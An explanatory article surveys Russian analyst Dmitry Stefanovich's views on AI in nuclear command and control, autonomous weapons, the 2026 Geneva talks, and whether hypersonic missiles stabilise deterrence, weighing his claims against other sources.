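# Dmitry Stefanovich on military AI, autonomous weapons and new strategic technologies

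## Who Stefanovich is and what he writes about

Dmitry Stefanovich is a Russian analyst of nuclear weapons and military technology. He works in Moscow as a research fellow at the Center for International Security of IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Since about 2017 he has written, in Russian and English, on how artificial intelligence (AI), cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and military satellites affect the risk of nuclear war. Russia and the United States own most of the world's nuclear warheads, and Russia publishes little about how it would command its own in a crisis. Foreign readers who want a Russian account therefore rely on Stefanovich and a few other civilian specialists who work from open sources and take part in talks abroad.

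### Career and affiliations

Stimson Center's *Dmitry Stefanovich* (2025), a podcast interview, covers Stefanovich's roots in Odessa and his involvement in the Sochi Olympics. He graduated with honours in international relations from MEPhI, Moscow's nuclear engineering university, and specialised in scientific and technical cooperation between states, according to PIR Center's *Dmitry Stefanovich*, a profile from a Moscow think tank on nuclear non-proliferation. In 2019 he was a visiting fellow at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, in its programme on arms control and emerging technologies.

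It is less clear when he joined IMEMO. A November 2019 interview in the magazine The Diplomat, Gady (2019), *Dmitry Stefanovich on Russia's Nuclear Forces and Doctrine*, introduced him as an "independent" analyst and gave only one affiliation, the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a think tank that the Russian government set up in 2010. By 2021 he was listing IMEMO as his affiliation in journal articles. He works there in the Sector of Military Economy and Innovations, according to a second profile, PIR Center's *Stefanovich, Dmitry V*. He also co-founded Vatfor, an international security project he runs with colleagues, partly through a Telegram channel.

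His other memberships are on both sides of the divide between Russia and the West. In 2022 and 2023, the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, he was in the first Young Professionals Network of the P5, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since 2023 he has taken part in the N5 track, an expert-level group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Dmitry Stefanovich* also lists "numerous" Track II dialogues, in which experts meet without representing their governments, and Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials join them. The European Leadership Network's *Dmitry Stefanovich* lists talks at events held by King's College London, several United Nations bodies and the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament. In Russia, he has sat on the PIR Center's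 advisory board since 2022, and in 2024 he joined the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy (SVOP), an association of Russian foreign-policy figures.

### IMEMO and the Russian state

IMEMO's full name is the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations. Yevgeny Primakov directed it in the 1980s and later became Russia's foreign minister and prime minister. The Academy of Sciences is a state body, so Stefanovich works for a state research institute, though not for a ministry or the armed forces. The institute does, however, work closely with organisations connected to the Foreign Ministry. It produced *Strategic Review 2025* (2026) with MGIMO, the ministry's university. The arms control scholar Alexei Arbatov edited the book, and Stefanovich is one of its eleven authors.

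The PIR Center is a non-governmental organisation, but it also has contact with Russian officials. The cover of its newsletter, *Информационный бюллетень* (2026), shows an October 2025 meeting at the Foreign Ministry with Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy minister. Stefanovich spoke to the centre about the 2026 NPT review conference on the sidelines of a seminar with the ambassador who had led Russia's delegation (Nosenko, 2026, *Concluding the review of the 11th NPT Review Conference*). A grant from the state-funded Russian Science Foundation paid for the research behind Stefanovich's main English article on technology.

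All this suggests that he hears how Russian officials reason and has something to lose by attacking them. Russian law punishes public criticism of the war, and he uses the official term for the war, "special military operation", in the title of a 2022 article. His silence on a point is therefore only weak evidence that he agrees with the government.

He does not necessarily speak for the state or know its secrets. He told Gady that no open information exists on how the Defence Ministry's warhead directorate and the armed services divide their duties, and his 2019 article on AI is based on published Russian engineering papers and a military encyclopaedia. He also departs from official positions. In August 2025, when Russian officials were warning of European preparations for war, he told the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva that Europeans were not planning aggression against Russia and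 were horrified at the state of their own arsenals. The station's guest page, *Дмитрий Стефанович*, quotes the remark at some length.

However, the departures concern definitions and the size of a threat, and seldom who is to blame for it. In Stefanovich (2025), *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, he calls American efforts to promote human control over nuclear AI "rather cynical" and judges that Russia's hypersonic missiles have so far had more of a stabilising effect. His account of how Russian specialists think is more trustworthy than his account of American motives, which is worth checking against other sources.

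Stefanovich has ties to both SVOP and RIAC, but these memberships do not reveal his opinions, because the institutions include people who disagree sharply. MEMRI's *Renowned Russian Academic Karaganov* (2023) summarises a 2023 article in which Sergei Karaganov, honorary chairman of SVOP's presidium, argued that the world must rely on nuclear deterrence through a long and unstable period until a new international order forms. RIAC published *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, an essay warning that Russian ideas for using nuclear weapons to end the war in Ukraine quickly risked "national suicide".

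### His main texts

These are the writings that bear most on technology and nuclear risk, in order of date:

- About 2017: an article for RIAC on cyber attacks against nuclear forces. Stefanovich argues that a false signal, or a sudden absence of signals, could move forces on high alert towards a launch. The article has no date, but one of its footnotes refers to 30 June 2017.
- 2019: a RIAC article on AI in Russia's nuclear forces, which followed a workshop of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Stefanovich separates AI that advises commanders from AI on board a weapon, and fears most that officers will come to judge a situation from machine output alone.
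- 2019: a second RIAC article, in which Stefanovich reviews an American report on cyber threats to nuclear weapons. He finds its scenarios realistic and doubts that governments will adopt its proposals.
- 2020: a chapter on AI in Russian strategic weapons for a SIPRI volume. The same project closed in June of that year with SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), which sets out technical and political measures to reduce the risk.
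- July 2020: Stefanovich (2020), *Russia's Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary on Russia's nuclear deterrence policy, which the government had just made public for the first time.
- 2021: Stefanovich (2021), *30+ лет стратегической стабильности* ("30+ Years of Strategic Stability"), a Russian journal article on whether the concept has stood still, evolved or decayed.
- 2022: a SIPRI paper with Kolja Brockmann on hypersonic missiles and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement under which member states limit exports of missile technology.
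- 2024: two chapters in the yearbook of the PIR Center, one on nuclear weapons and arms control and the other on new types of conventional weapons.
- 2025: the article on disruptive technologies, in the journal Russia in Global Affairs. It is his broadest statement in English and covers hypersonic weapons, AI and outer space together.
- September 2026: *Стабильная стратегичность* (roughly, "Stable Strategicness"), in the journal's Russian edition, on how the meaning of strategic stability keeps widening. A note at its head describes the views in it as personal.

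The three journal articles and the SIPRI work include references that readers can check. The RIAC pieces are commentary with few or no footnotes, but they are the most detailed source for much of his early thinking on AI.

His remarks to the media are another kind of evidence, because although he is a frequent guest and source, an editor usually chooses which of his sentences to keep. On 16 November 2026, three days before a planned meeting of Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told Lenta.ru, in *Вероятность соглашения России, США и Китая по ядерному оружию оценили* (2026), that a three-way nuclear agreement looked extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought the leaders might at best compare their concerns and priorities. They could also declare that none of them sought nuclear superiority or meant to undermine the others' ability to retaliate, though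 he did not find that especially realistic either. The same evening, RT's *Эксперт Стефанович* (2026) relayed another comment he had given to Lenta.ru, that China thinks three-way talks premature while the American and Russian arsenals remain larger, and that Russia would rather bring in other nuclear powers. Both items draw on one day's conversation with one outlet, but a reader who found them separately might count them as several interventions.

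Shortening his quotations can also change their emphasis. Govorit Moskva's *Эксперт РАН рассказал о стремлении властей США «укрепить ядерное сдерживание»* excerpts a radio broadcast from earlier that month in which he discussed American interest in "theatre" nuclear weapons, which are meant for a regional battlefield. He first gave the American rationale that if Russia or China used a nuclear weapon in a limited way, the United States would want to be able to respond in a limited way, and it believes this ability strengthens deterrence. He then added that the countries being targeted see preparation for limited nuclear war. The second point would read as an accusation if quoted alone, but together the two points describe how two governments interpret the same weapon differently, which is close to how he argues in his scholarly work.

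### The concepts behind his work

In nuclear strategy, a first strike aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever remains. If each side is confident that enough of its weapons would survive, neither gains anything by attacking first, so planners put great effort into making their forces survivable. Stefanovich explained to Gady that forces can survive by being mobile, concealed or hardened, and that Russia spreads its strategic warheads over land-based missiles, submarines and heavy bombers.

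Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, is a state of relations in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first, but usage varies a good deal. In a 2021 article, Stefanovich described it as relations with a minimal chance of large-scale armed conflict between great powers, which includes non-nuclear war. In *Стабильная стратегичность* (2026), he called the narrow definitions the most elegant and contrasted them with statements by the leadership of Russia's Defence Ministry that stretch the term to include terrorism and information warfare.

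The narrow sense is practical because any new weapon or piece of software can be tested by asking whether it gives either side a reason to strike first. But, as Stefanovich concedes in the 2025 article, two countries can be stable by this measure and still fight below the nuclear threshold, where new technologies offer more and more options.

Early-warning systems are the satellites and radars that detect a missile attack. The satellites pick up the heat of a launch, and ground radars later track the approaching warheads. These systems are part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a weapon alone does not deter anybody, because warheads, delivery vehicles and warning satellites need links to political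 leaders and commanders. Those links must let every valid order through and block everything else.

Warning matters so much because Russia aims to be able to fire once it has no doubt that enemy missiles are on their way, without waiting for them to land, since its own missiles in fixed silos might not survive. Stefanovich told Gady that this posture is officially called "reciprocal counter-strike", and compared it to what Americans call launch under attack, with some elements of launch on warning.

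Suppose that, during a military crisis, satellite data indicate that a group of missiles has been launched from enemy territory. Intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive. Once officers have processed the signal and reached the president, perhaps ten minutes remain to decide. The country could lose much of its land-based force by waiting if the warning is true, but launching on a false warning would start the war that the force exists to prevent.

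*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), the American report that Stefanovich reviewed, lists a false warning of this kind first among its four scenarios. Stefanovich replied that the scenario is simplified. He argued that a warning system has many parts, that a decision to retaliate based on only one of them is highly improbable, and that the chance of all of them failing or being hacked and giving the same false information is very low. Leonid Ryabikhin, who has also held a research position at IMEMO, is more worried. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), he writes that human error, technical faults and natural events can cause malfunctions and bad decisions, and he thinks the lack of contact between the American and Russian militaries makes them more dangerous.

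The two are closer than they look, because Stefanovich added the qualification that the threat of a hasty decision grows when nuclear powers are already in a military crisis. Separate sensors protect well against a broken satellite, but much less well against a hasty decision by a leader who already expects an attack and has ten minutes to find out whether it has begun.

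## AI in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons

A leader with ten minutes to judge a missile warning relies on data that people or software have sorted. Much of Stefanovich's writing on AI is about what happens when software does the sorting. The rest is about software inside the weapon itself, which he treats as a separate problem.

### What the Rocket Forces mean by AI

In his 2019 article, Stefanovich quotes the online encyclopaedia of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles. The encyclopaedia defines military AI as a field of research in which "models, systems, and devices imitate human intellectual activity", meaning perception and logical inference. In his chapter of the SIPRI volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020), he adds that the entry dates from 2011 or earlier.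 The Rocket Forces are interested mainly in decision-support systems, missile guidance and expert systems.

An expert system is an older kind of AI. Its designers store specialists' knowledge in the program, an "inference engine" applies that knowledge to a new case, and another component shows the user how the program reached its answer. A machine-learning program instead learns patterns from data, and usually cannot show how it reached its answer. Stefanovich remarks that the Russian definition is somewhat limited and fits "narrow" AI best. It is also broad enough to include a rule-based program from the 1980s, so readers can infer little about how advanced the software is from the statement that Russia's nuclear forces use AI.

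Stefanovich considers it crucial to separate AI that supports decisions at headquarters from AI that steers a weapon, because the two have different safeguards against error. An officer can reject bad advice, but nobody can overrule a missile's software once the missile is in flight and out of contact, so its designers have to anticipate the errors. By 2025 he was calling the division rough and conceding that the categories can overlap, especially in drone swarms, where the weapons may also serve as a command post.

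The scheme does not cover weapons production, which he has since raised as a danger. In September 2026 he told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that AI can greatly simplify the production of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He pointed to reports by the American AI company Anthropic of non-state groups, and sometimes states, using AI to develop or improve weapons, missiles and drones.

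### Advice to commanders

Stefanovich sees two main tasks for AI in early warning. One is threat assessment, working out how large an attack is, where it came from and what the attacker may intend. The other is damage forecasting, estimating what the attack will destroy. With both assessments, commanders could prepare a response sooner. If they chose to retaliate, machine learning could help them move forces out of the way of incoming warheads and adjust the strike plan, using data that software merges from many sensors in real time.

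It is hard to tell how much of this exists. Stefanovich wrote in 2020 that the Rocket Forces already used elements of AI to support human decisions, but he does not clearly separate what Russia has from what it plans, and he names no AI system in use for early warning. The specific Russian research he cites is about logistics.

In 2015 a group of Russian researchers proposed an automated system for supplying units that operate road-mobile intercontinental missiles, including in wartime. These units survive by moving around, so supplies have to be delivered to changing locations. Stefanovich reports estimates that the system could improve management, keep communications working under electronic attack and reduce the amount of information units have to transmit. The researchers published a mathematical model, and he does not report that any unit adopted the system.

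In 2018, a second group built a neural network to predict the remaining working life of missile system parts. The network learned how much weight to give each diagnostic sign of wear. The researchers ran a full-scale experiment, but on air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich still thought the method promising, because the Rocket Forces keep many old missiles in service and have repeatedly extended their working lives. Western specialists also see value in predictive maintenance, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, lists among the potential benefits of AI for nuclear forces. Neither Russian study provides evidence of how software would perform during an attack.

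### A human who sees only what the machine supplies

Stefanovich worries most about software that shapes how officers understand an attack, even if it cannot launch weapons. Sensors produce more data than officers can read, so software filters and merges the data, then adds an interpretation, for example that an attack is probably under way and that missile silos are its likely target. Officers with little time begin to base their own assessments on these conclusions alone. A person still assesses the situation, makes the decision and gives the order, which satisfies the rule that a human must decide, but all of that person's information about the attack comes from the machine.

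He also notes that hostile interference matters more in that case. An attacker who corrupts the source data, or the software that prepares the options, could influence a launch decision without reaching the launch system. In the 2019 article he called the prospect of officers relying solely on machine data "much more threatening", apparently compared with automatic launch, which he had just discussed.

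Stefanovich does not make the connection himself, but this worry weakens the reassurance in his review of the American cyber report that a warning system's many parts protect against a false alarm. They do so only if somebody can compare their data. If one program merges the satellite and radar data before an officer sees them, an error in the program can make independent sensors appear to agree.

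Other specialists hold a similar view. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, uses the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to trust computers too much. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across the command system may create false confidence in the information leaders use to understand events.

Stefanovich offers little direct evidence that officers would behave this way. The closest is a footnote in his 2025 article, where he says people have approved the suggestions of AI-assisted systems in numerous cases, citing Lavender, software that Israel used to designate targets in Gaza. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Targeting staff in a conventional war may approve many strikes and fall into a routine, whereas a president would face a nuclear decision perhaps once and have every reason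 to doubt what the system showed. But the president would also have far less time, and no experience of when the system tends to be wrong.

### Perimetr

Russia already has a Soviet-built system, known as Perimetr or Dead Hand, for passing on launch orders if the leadership is destroyed. Stefanovich describes it as one more circuit of nuclear command, which works together with "signal" missiles that relay the orders. His description is more modest than the machine in charge of nuclear war that many Western readers imagine. He wrote in 2019 and 2020 that humans always remained in the chain and that autonomous launch was only a theoretical possibility.

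But he also wrote in the 2020 chapter that a fully automated launch process was technically feasible and that elements of it might already be in place. He thought Russia might again consider delegating launch authority to Perimetr in advance if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly, for example if the United States deployed intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in Europe. He does not explain why, but missiles based closer to Russia would take less time to arrive, so leaders would be more likely to die or lose contact before they could give an order. That would make arranging the order beforehand more attractive.

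This is a conjecture about what a Russian government might do, and the source Stefanovich cites only partly supports it. In that source, a 2018 interview, Colonel General Viktor Esin's headline statement was that American missiles in Europe would force Russia to replace launch under attack with a doctrine of pre-emptive strike. A state that fears losing its leadership could automate its retaliation, but it could also plan to strike first, which is what Esin's statement was about.

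The kind of automation Russia would use also matters. The War on the Rocks article describes Dead Hand as hard-coded and rules-based, and argues that an opaque machine-learning system in the same role could be more dangerous because people might not understand how it reached its decisions. The article also argues that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use at all. Stefanovich's condition identifies the circumstances in which that might change.

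### AI on board weapons

Stefanovich thought in 2020 that machine learning might be most useful to warfare in targeting. Image-processing software can identify a target's type, exact location and weak points. Planners can then allocate warheads more efficiently and choose their explosive yields. He discusses this under automated warfare, but much of the work takes place at a headquarters before any weapon is launched, so it belongs at least partly under advice to commanders.

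The case for on-board guidance is clearest for hypersonic glide vehicles such as Russia's Avangard. These vehicles fly so fast that the air around them heats into plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma interferes with radio signals to and from the vehicle, so operators cannot reliably send corrections, and it also hampers the vehicle's own sensors. Stefanovich concludes that sophisticated on-board control seems an appropriate solution.

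But he infers this from the physics and cites no disclosure that Avangard uses AI. Ballistic missiles have steered themselves for decades with gyroscopes and accelerometers, so a vehicle that flies without outside help does not necessarily learn or choose anything. A 2017 report he cites from the newspaper Izvestia put the arrival of "self-learning" Russian cruise missiles at 2050.

AI could also help warheads get past missile defences. A defender has to tell real warheads from decoys and predict where the real ones will go. Stefanovich suggested that AI could make decoys behave like real warheads and make real warheads change course at random. He expected such improvements to strengthen Russia's ability to retaliate, which he thought would strengthen strategic stability.

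Poseidon is a large uncrewed underwater vehicle that Russia is developing for its navy. It needs autonomy because a signal sent under water may never arrive, or an enemy may intercept it and locate the vehicle. In 2019 Stefanovich described Poseidon as a way to deliver a megaton-class nuclear warhead, and said the vehicle could also gather information or lay mines precisely. A year later he wrote that, "despite popular belief", it might be used for those other tasks instead of nuclear delivery. This ambiguity is a problem because a foreign navy that detects the vehicle cannot know which task it is performing.

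He was more worried about encounters between autonomous systems "under different flags." Suppose a Russian and an American underwater drone meet near waters where missile submarines patrol. Each is programmed to treat a close approach as hostile, and neither can contact its operators for instructions without revealing its position. If one disables the other, the two governments may learn only that a drone has vanished near the submarines they rely on for retaliation. A confrontation could then begin without either government having decided to start one, even if relations between them were good.

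The same concern has since spread beyond naval specialists. RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) summarises a warning by The Economist that a clash between two armies using AI could escalate out of control, because robotic systems may decide faster than people can assess the consequences. In 2019 Stefanovich thought the remedy had to include international law, such as additions to existing conventions and bilateral agreements on preventing incidents.

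### Lethal autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. In the 2025 article, Stefanovich says the main ethical difficulty is that such weapons blur human responsibility. If one kills the wrong people, the commander who sent it, the operator who monitored it and the company that trained its software can each blame one of the others. Even so, he writes that "the total abolition of all autonomy in combat systems is unrealistic". He prefers some transparency about the chain of decisions between operator and weapon, and mentions anti-ship missiles and air defences as examples.

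He is surely right that armed forces will not give up all autonomy. Air defences have to react to missiles that arrive within seconds, and navies have relied on automatic modes for decades. But few advocates of stricter rules ask for total abolition. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the November 2026 conference, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the UN talks in Geneva are about which weapons to forbid and which to regulate. Stefanovich's objection leaves open whether states should ban some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, and limit the rest.

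Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, favours stricter rules. She said the outcome of the Geneva conference "threatens human control and human life" and questioned whether the present negotiating framework was viable, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). She and Stefanovich both see a danger to human responsibility, but they differ over whether transparency between states would be enough to protect it. Transparency could help investigators establish who was responsible for a strike, but it would not stop a state from openly deploying a weapon that leaves no one responsible.

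The conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026. The treaty restricts particular kinds of arms, and its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and most states supported work towards a treaty. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

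According to Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. He says the United States also helped to weaken the text. Thöni confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" but did not name them.

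Russia's reported stance in Geneva was therefore more restrictive than Stefanovich's 2019 recommendation to add to international conventions. He has continued to support legal limits in general. *Стабильная стратегичность*, published two months before the conference, argues that lasting peaceful coexistence requires legally binding restrictions on what states may do and by what means.

### Are American calls for human control cynical?

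Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that a person must judge and decide on a use of force, not merely approve it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* puts it first among five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. Stefanovich objects to how the United States has promoted it. In the 2025 article, he accuses Washington of trying to impose its views in an extremely sensitive area. He calls this "rather cynical" because the United States has declared its own interest in nuclear AI and hires private companies to pursue it. One of his examples is Lattice, software from the American arms company Anduril. He says it will autonomously exchange and process data from military satellites, including for early warning.

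Stefanovich illustrates American interest in nuclear AI with Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), which covers a speech by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Cotton said that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities", and in the next sentence he said that the United States must never let AI make the decisions. Some listeners still thought he was proposing machine control, and about three weeks later he complained that they had misread him. He wanted AI to sort data that would otherwise go unused and to help him give the president options in minutes instead of hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

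The agreement with China is just as specific. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that a Chinese government summary included the same point. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not limit AI that processes warning data or drafts options for a commander.

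These positions do not contradict each other, because a government can use AI for advice and still insist that a person decides. Stefanovich relies on the same distinction when he says that in Russia AI supports commanders and humans stay in the chain. If the combination is cynical in the United States, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable in Russia, except that Russia has not urged it on others. "Impose" is also a strong word for what the Americans did. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that in May 2024 a State Department official said the United States would welcome the same statement from China and Russia.

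His worry about human judgement that relies on machine-supplied information gives him a better argument. If a president knows only what software has selected, a promise that the president will decide protects much less than it seems to. Cotton asked for faster options and automatically merged data, which could produce that situation. Stefanovich seems to have had this in mind, since he attached his footnote about people approving machine suggestions to this passage. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a related criticism from the American side and calls the Lima statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders were never likely to hand the launch decision to a machine.

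This supports the charge that the pledge is incomplete. The record gives little sign of cynicism, which would mean that American officials knew the pledge was hollow and promoted it for advantage. The American nuclear policy review of 2022, which ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes, promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, so it covered more of the process of informing the president than the Lima statement did. Cotton, in the speech that Stefanovich cites, called for research into the risks of the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions.

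It is more reasonable to question how much the American assurances mean in practice. Jon Wolfsthal, an American arms control specialist, says in Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that, as far as he can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether and how to put AI into nuclear command. A senior Trump administration official would say only that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons. Cotton has since left Strategic Command, and his speeches do not bind his successor.

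Russia has not declared that it will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Horowitz (2026) lists France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States as states that have, but not Russia. If humans always remain in the chain, as Stefanovich says they do even in Perimetr, Russia could make the same declaration without changing its forces or revealing how it commands them.

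## Which new technologies make nuclear war more likely

Even if states promise that humans will make launch decisions, missiles, malware and satellites could still put those humans under pressure to launch. Stefanovich generally holds that no technology is stabilising or destabilising in itself. In the 2025 article, he writes that much depends on how a state would use a technology, and that almost any move provokes a countermove. Perception also matters, because a government may see nearly any new strategic system as a rival's attempt to gain an advantage.

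He sorts new military technologies into three classes:

- **Support:** supercomputers, quantum technologies, and satellites for observation and communication.
- **Combat:** new propulsion for missiles, such as scramjets, engines that burn fuel in air moving faster than sound.
- **Universal:** machine learning, AI for logistics, heat-resistant materials and new propellants.

These classes describe what a technology does for an army, so they do not predict its effect on stability. Supercomputers, for example, let nuclear powers maintain their warheads without live tests, which helps preserve the moratorium on testing. But simulations could also help a new nuclear state develop a weapon without a test, as Stefanovich notes in *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, a PIR Center yearbook chapter from autumn 2025. PIR Center's bulletin *Yaderny Kontrol* (2026) lists the chapter under his name.

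The chapter is more useful here because it lists opposing effects of the same technology. One is counterforce, an attack on an adversary's nuclear forces meant to weaken its retaliation.

| Technology | Stabilising effects | Destabilising effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic weapons | Get through missile defences, which secures retaliation; might allow smaller arsenals | Improve counterforce; encourage an arms race |
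| AI | Strengthens nuclear command; makes early warning more reliable | Improves targeting for counterforce; helps missile defences recognise decoys and hit warheads |

Stefanovich expects the destabilising effects to be more likely if the major powers do not communicate properly.

### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Some are gliders that a ballistic missile carries up and releases, and others are cruise missiles with their own engines. Brockmann and Stefanovich (2022), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Systems and Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, call the focus on their speed misleading, since ordinary intercontinental warheads can be faster. Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024), in *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, calculated that a glider would cover 8,500 kilometres in 28 minutes and an ordinary warhead in 31. A warhead on a flatter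 ballistic path would arrive two to four minutes before the glider.

The gliders' low altitude matters more. The American interceptors that defend large areas find warheads in space with infrared sensors, which heat would blind below about 100 kilometres. Gliders fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, so those interceptors cannot engage them. A state with gliders can be more confident that its surviving weapons will reach their targets, and Stefanovich infers that it might then need fewer warheads.

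Whether gliders let a state manage with fewer warheads also depends on the other side's weapons. Suppose a state wants to be able to land 100 warheads after suffering a first strike (the numbers here are invented). If half its warheads survive and half of those get through the defences, a quarter arrive, so it needs 400. If gliders raise the share that gets through to 80%, then 40% arrive and it needs only 250. But if the adversary's new weapons also cut survival to 30%, only 24% arrive, and the state needs about 417.

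The saving disappears once survival falls to about 31%. A state can improve penetration by buying gliders, but its adversary's purchases partly determine how many of its weapons survive. This helps explain why Stefanovich thinks new arms control agreements may require parity in hypersonic weapons.

### Have Russia's hypersonic weapons been stabilising?

Stefanovich claims that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilising than destabilising. He counts four missiles as hypersonic: Avangard, an intercontinental glider; Zircon, a naval cruise missile; Kinzhal, an air-launched missile; and Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile.

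This list is broad. The 2022 paper classed Kinzhal as "aeroballistic", a ballistic missile that flies mostly in the atmosphere and can manoeuvre somewhat, and left open whether Zircon was a cruise missile. In PIR Center's *Chapter 5. Assessing Development of New Types of Conventional Weapons* (2024), Stefanovich included aeroballistic missiles if they manoeuvre during a long hypersonic flight through the atmosphere. In *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean*, Warren (2025) doubts that Kinzhal qualifies, because it follows a predictable path.

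The case for Oreshnik is weaker still. Missile Matters' *The Oreshnik Problem for Europe* traces it to the RS-26, a ballistic missile Russia developed to carry nuclear warheads. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, says it can overwhelm NATO's defences because it carries multiple warheads. Stefanovich observes that North Korea, Iran and Yemen's Houthis seem to call weapons hypersonic for status. Russia could have the same motive.

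Avangard is the only one of the four with intercontinental range, so the argument about secure retaliation against American missile defences applies mainly to it. Western specialists support Stefanovich on this point. Fetter and colleagues agree that gliders should strengthen confidence in retaliation. Warren finds that Russia's new weapons do this without improving its ability to destroy American nuclear forces, since they are not much more accurate than older ones and Russia would need far more of them.

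Fetter and colleagues are more critical of gliders' effect on warning. The United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles while an attack is on its way, but only after both satellites and radars have detected it. Because gliders fly low, radars detect them later than ordinary warheads. In their example of a Russian attack on the missile base at Minot, North Dakota, the president would have 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an ordinary warhead, but only two minutes after it confirmed a glider. They also warn that a defender cannot predict where a glider will land, so during a war in Europe a government might mistake a strike on an airfield for an attack on its missile launchers or warning radars and respond before impact.

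The danger is limited at present because Russia has few gliders. Fetter and colleagues estimate that Russia would need hundreds to threaten most of the 400 American silos, and 19FortyFive, a defence news site, puts the number of deployed Avangards at about a dozen. But a dozen gliders also add little to Russia's ability to retaliate. Brockmann and Stefanovich wrote that traditional intercontinental missiles may already be largely invulnerable to current defences. Avangard is therefore mainly insurance against better American defences in future. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021) describes the purpose of Russia's new strategic weapons in the same way.

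For the shorter-range missiles, Stefanovich argues instead that non-nuclear hypersonic weapons let a state delay using nuclear ones. This is plausible, because a commander with an effective conventional option has less need of a nuclear one. But in the 2024 chapter he warned that new conventional weapons make escalation to nuclear use "much smoother" and could make such use more comfortable. Kinzhal can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and Oreshnik very likely can too. The conventional option is also weaker than Russia advertised. According to Warren's *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities* (2025), Kinzhal and Zircon have got through Ukraine's more basic defences more often than older missiles did, but American Patriot interceptors can still shoot them down.

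American reactions also count against the claim. *Missing the mark*, an article in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, argues that the new weapons have made Russia less secure by encouraging the United States to respond in kind and by obstructing a successor to New START, the treaty that limited both countries' strategic arsenals until February 2026. Stefanovich partly answered this in *The world will not collapse on February 5* (Subbotin, 2026), where he said that Russia voluntarily brought Avangard under New START and that Americans inspected it. That shows states can regulate a new long-range weapon if they want to, but New START did not cover Kinzhal or Oreshnik.

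On balance, his claim is reasonable for Avangard, whose effect has been small, and doubtful for the other three.

### Artificial intelligence

The uses of AI that Stefanovich lists affect the same two quantities as in the worked example. AI that finds mobile launchers reduces the number of weapons that would survive a first strike. AI that tells decoys from real warheads reduces the number that would get through. AI that strengthens command has the opposite effect, because surviving weapons are useful only if the order to fire reaches them. Stefanovich says AI could make nuclear retaliation "inevitable".

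Stefanovich counts more reliable early warning as a benefit of AI, but a warning is stabilising only if the attack is real. He also worries about officers who know only what a machine tells them, which suggests that the same software could make a false alarm more convincing. His assessment would be more accurate if it listed AI in early warning as both a benefit and a risk.

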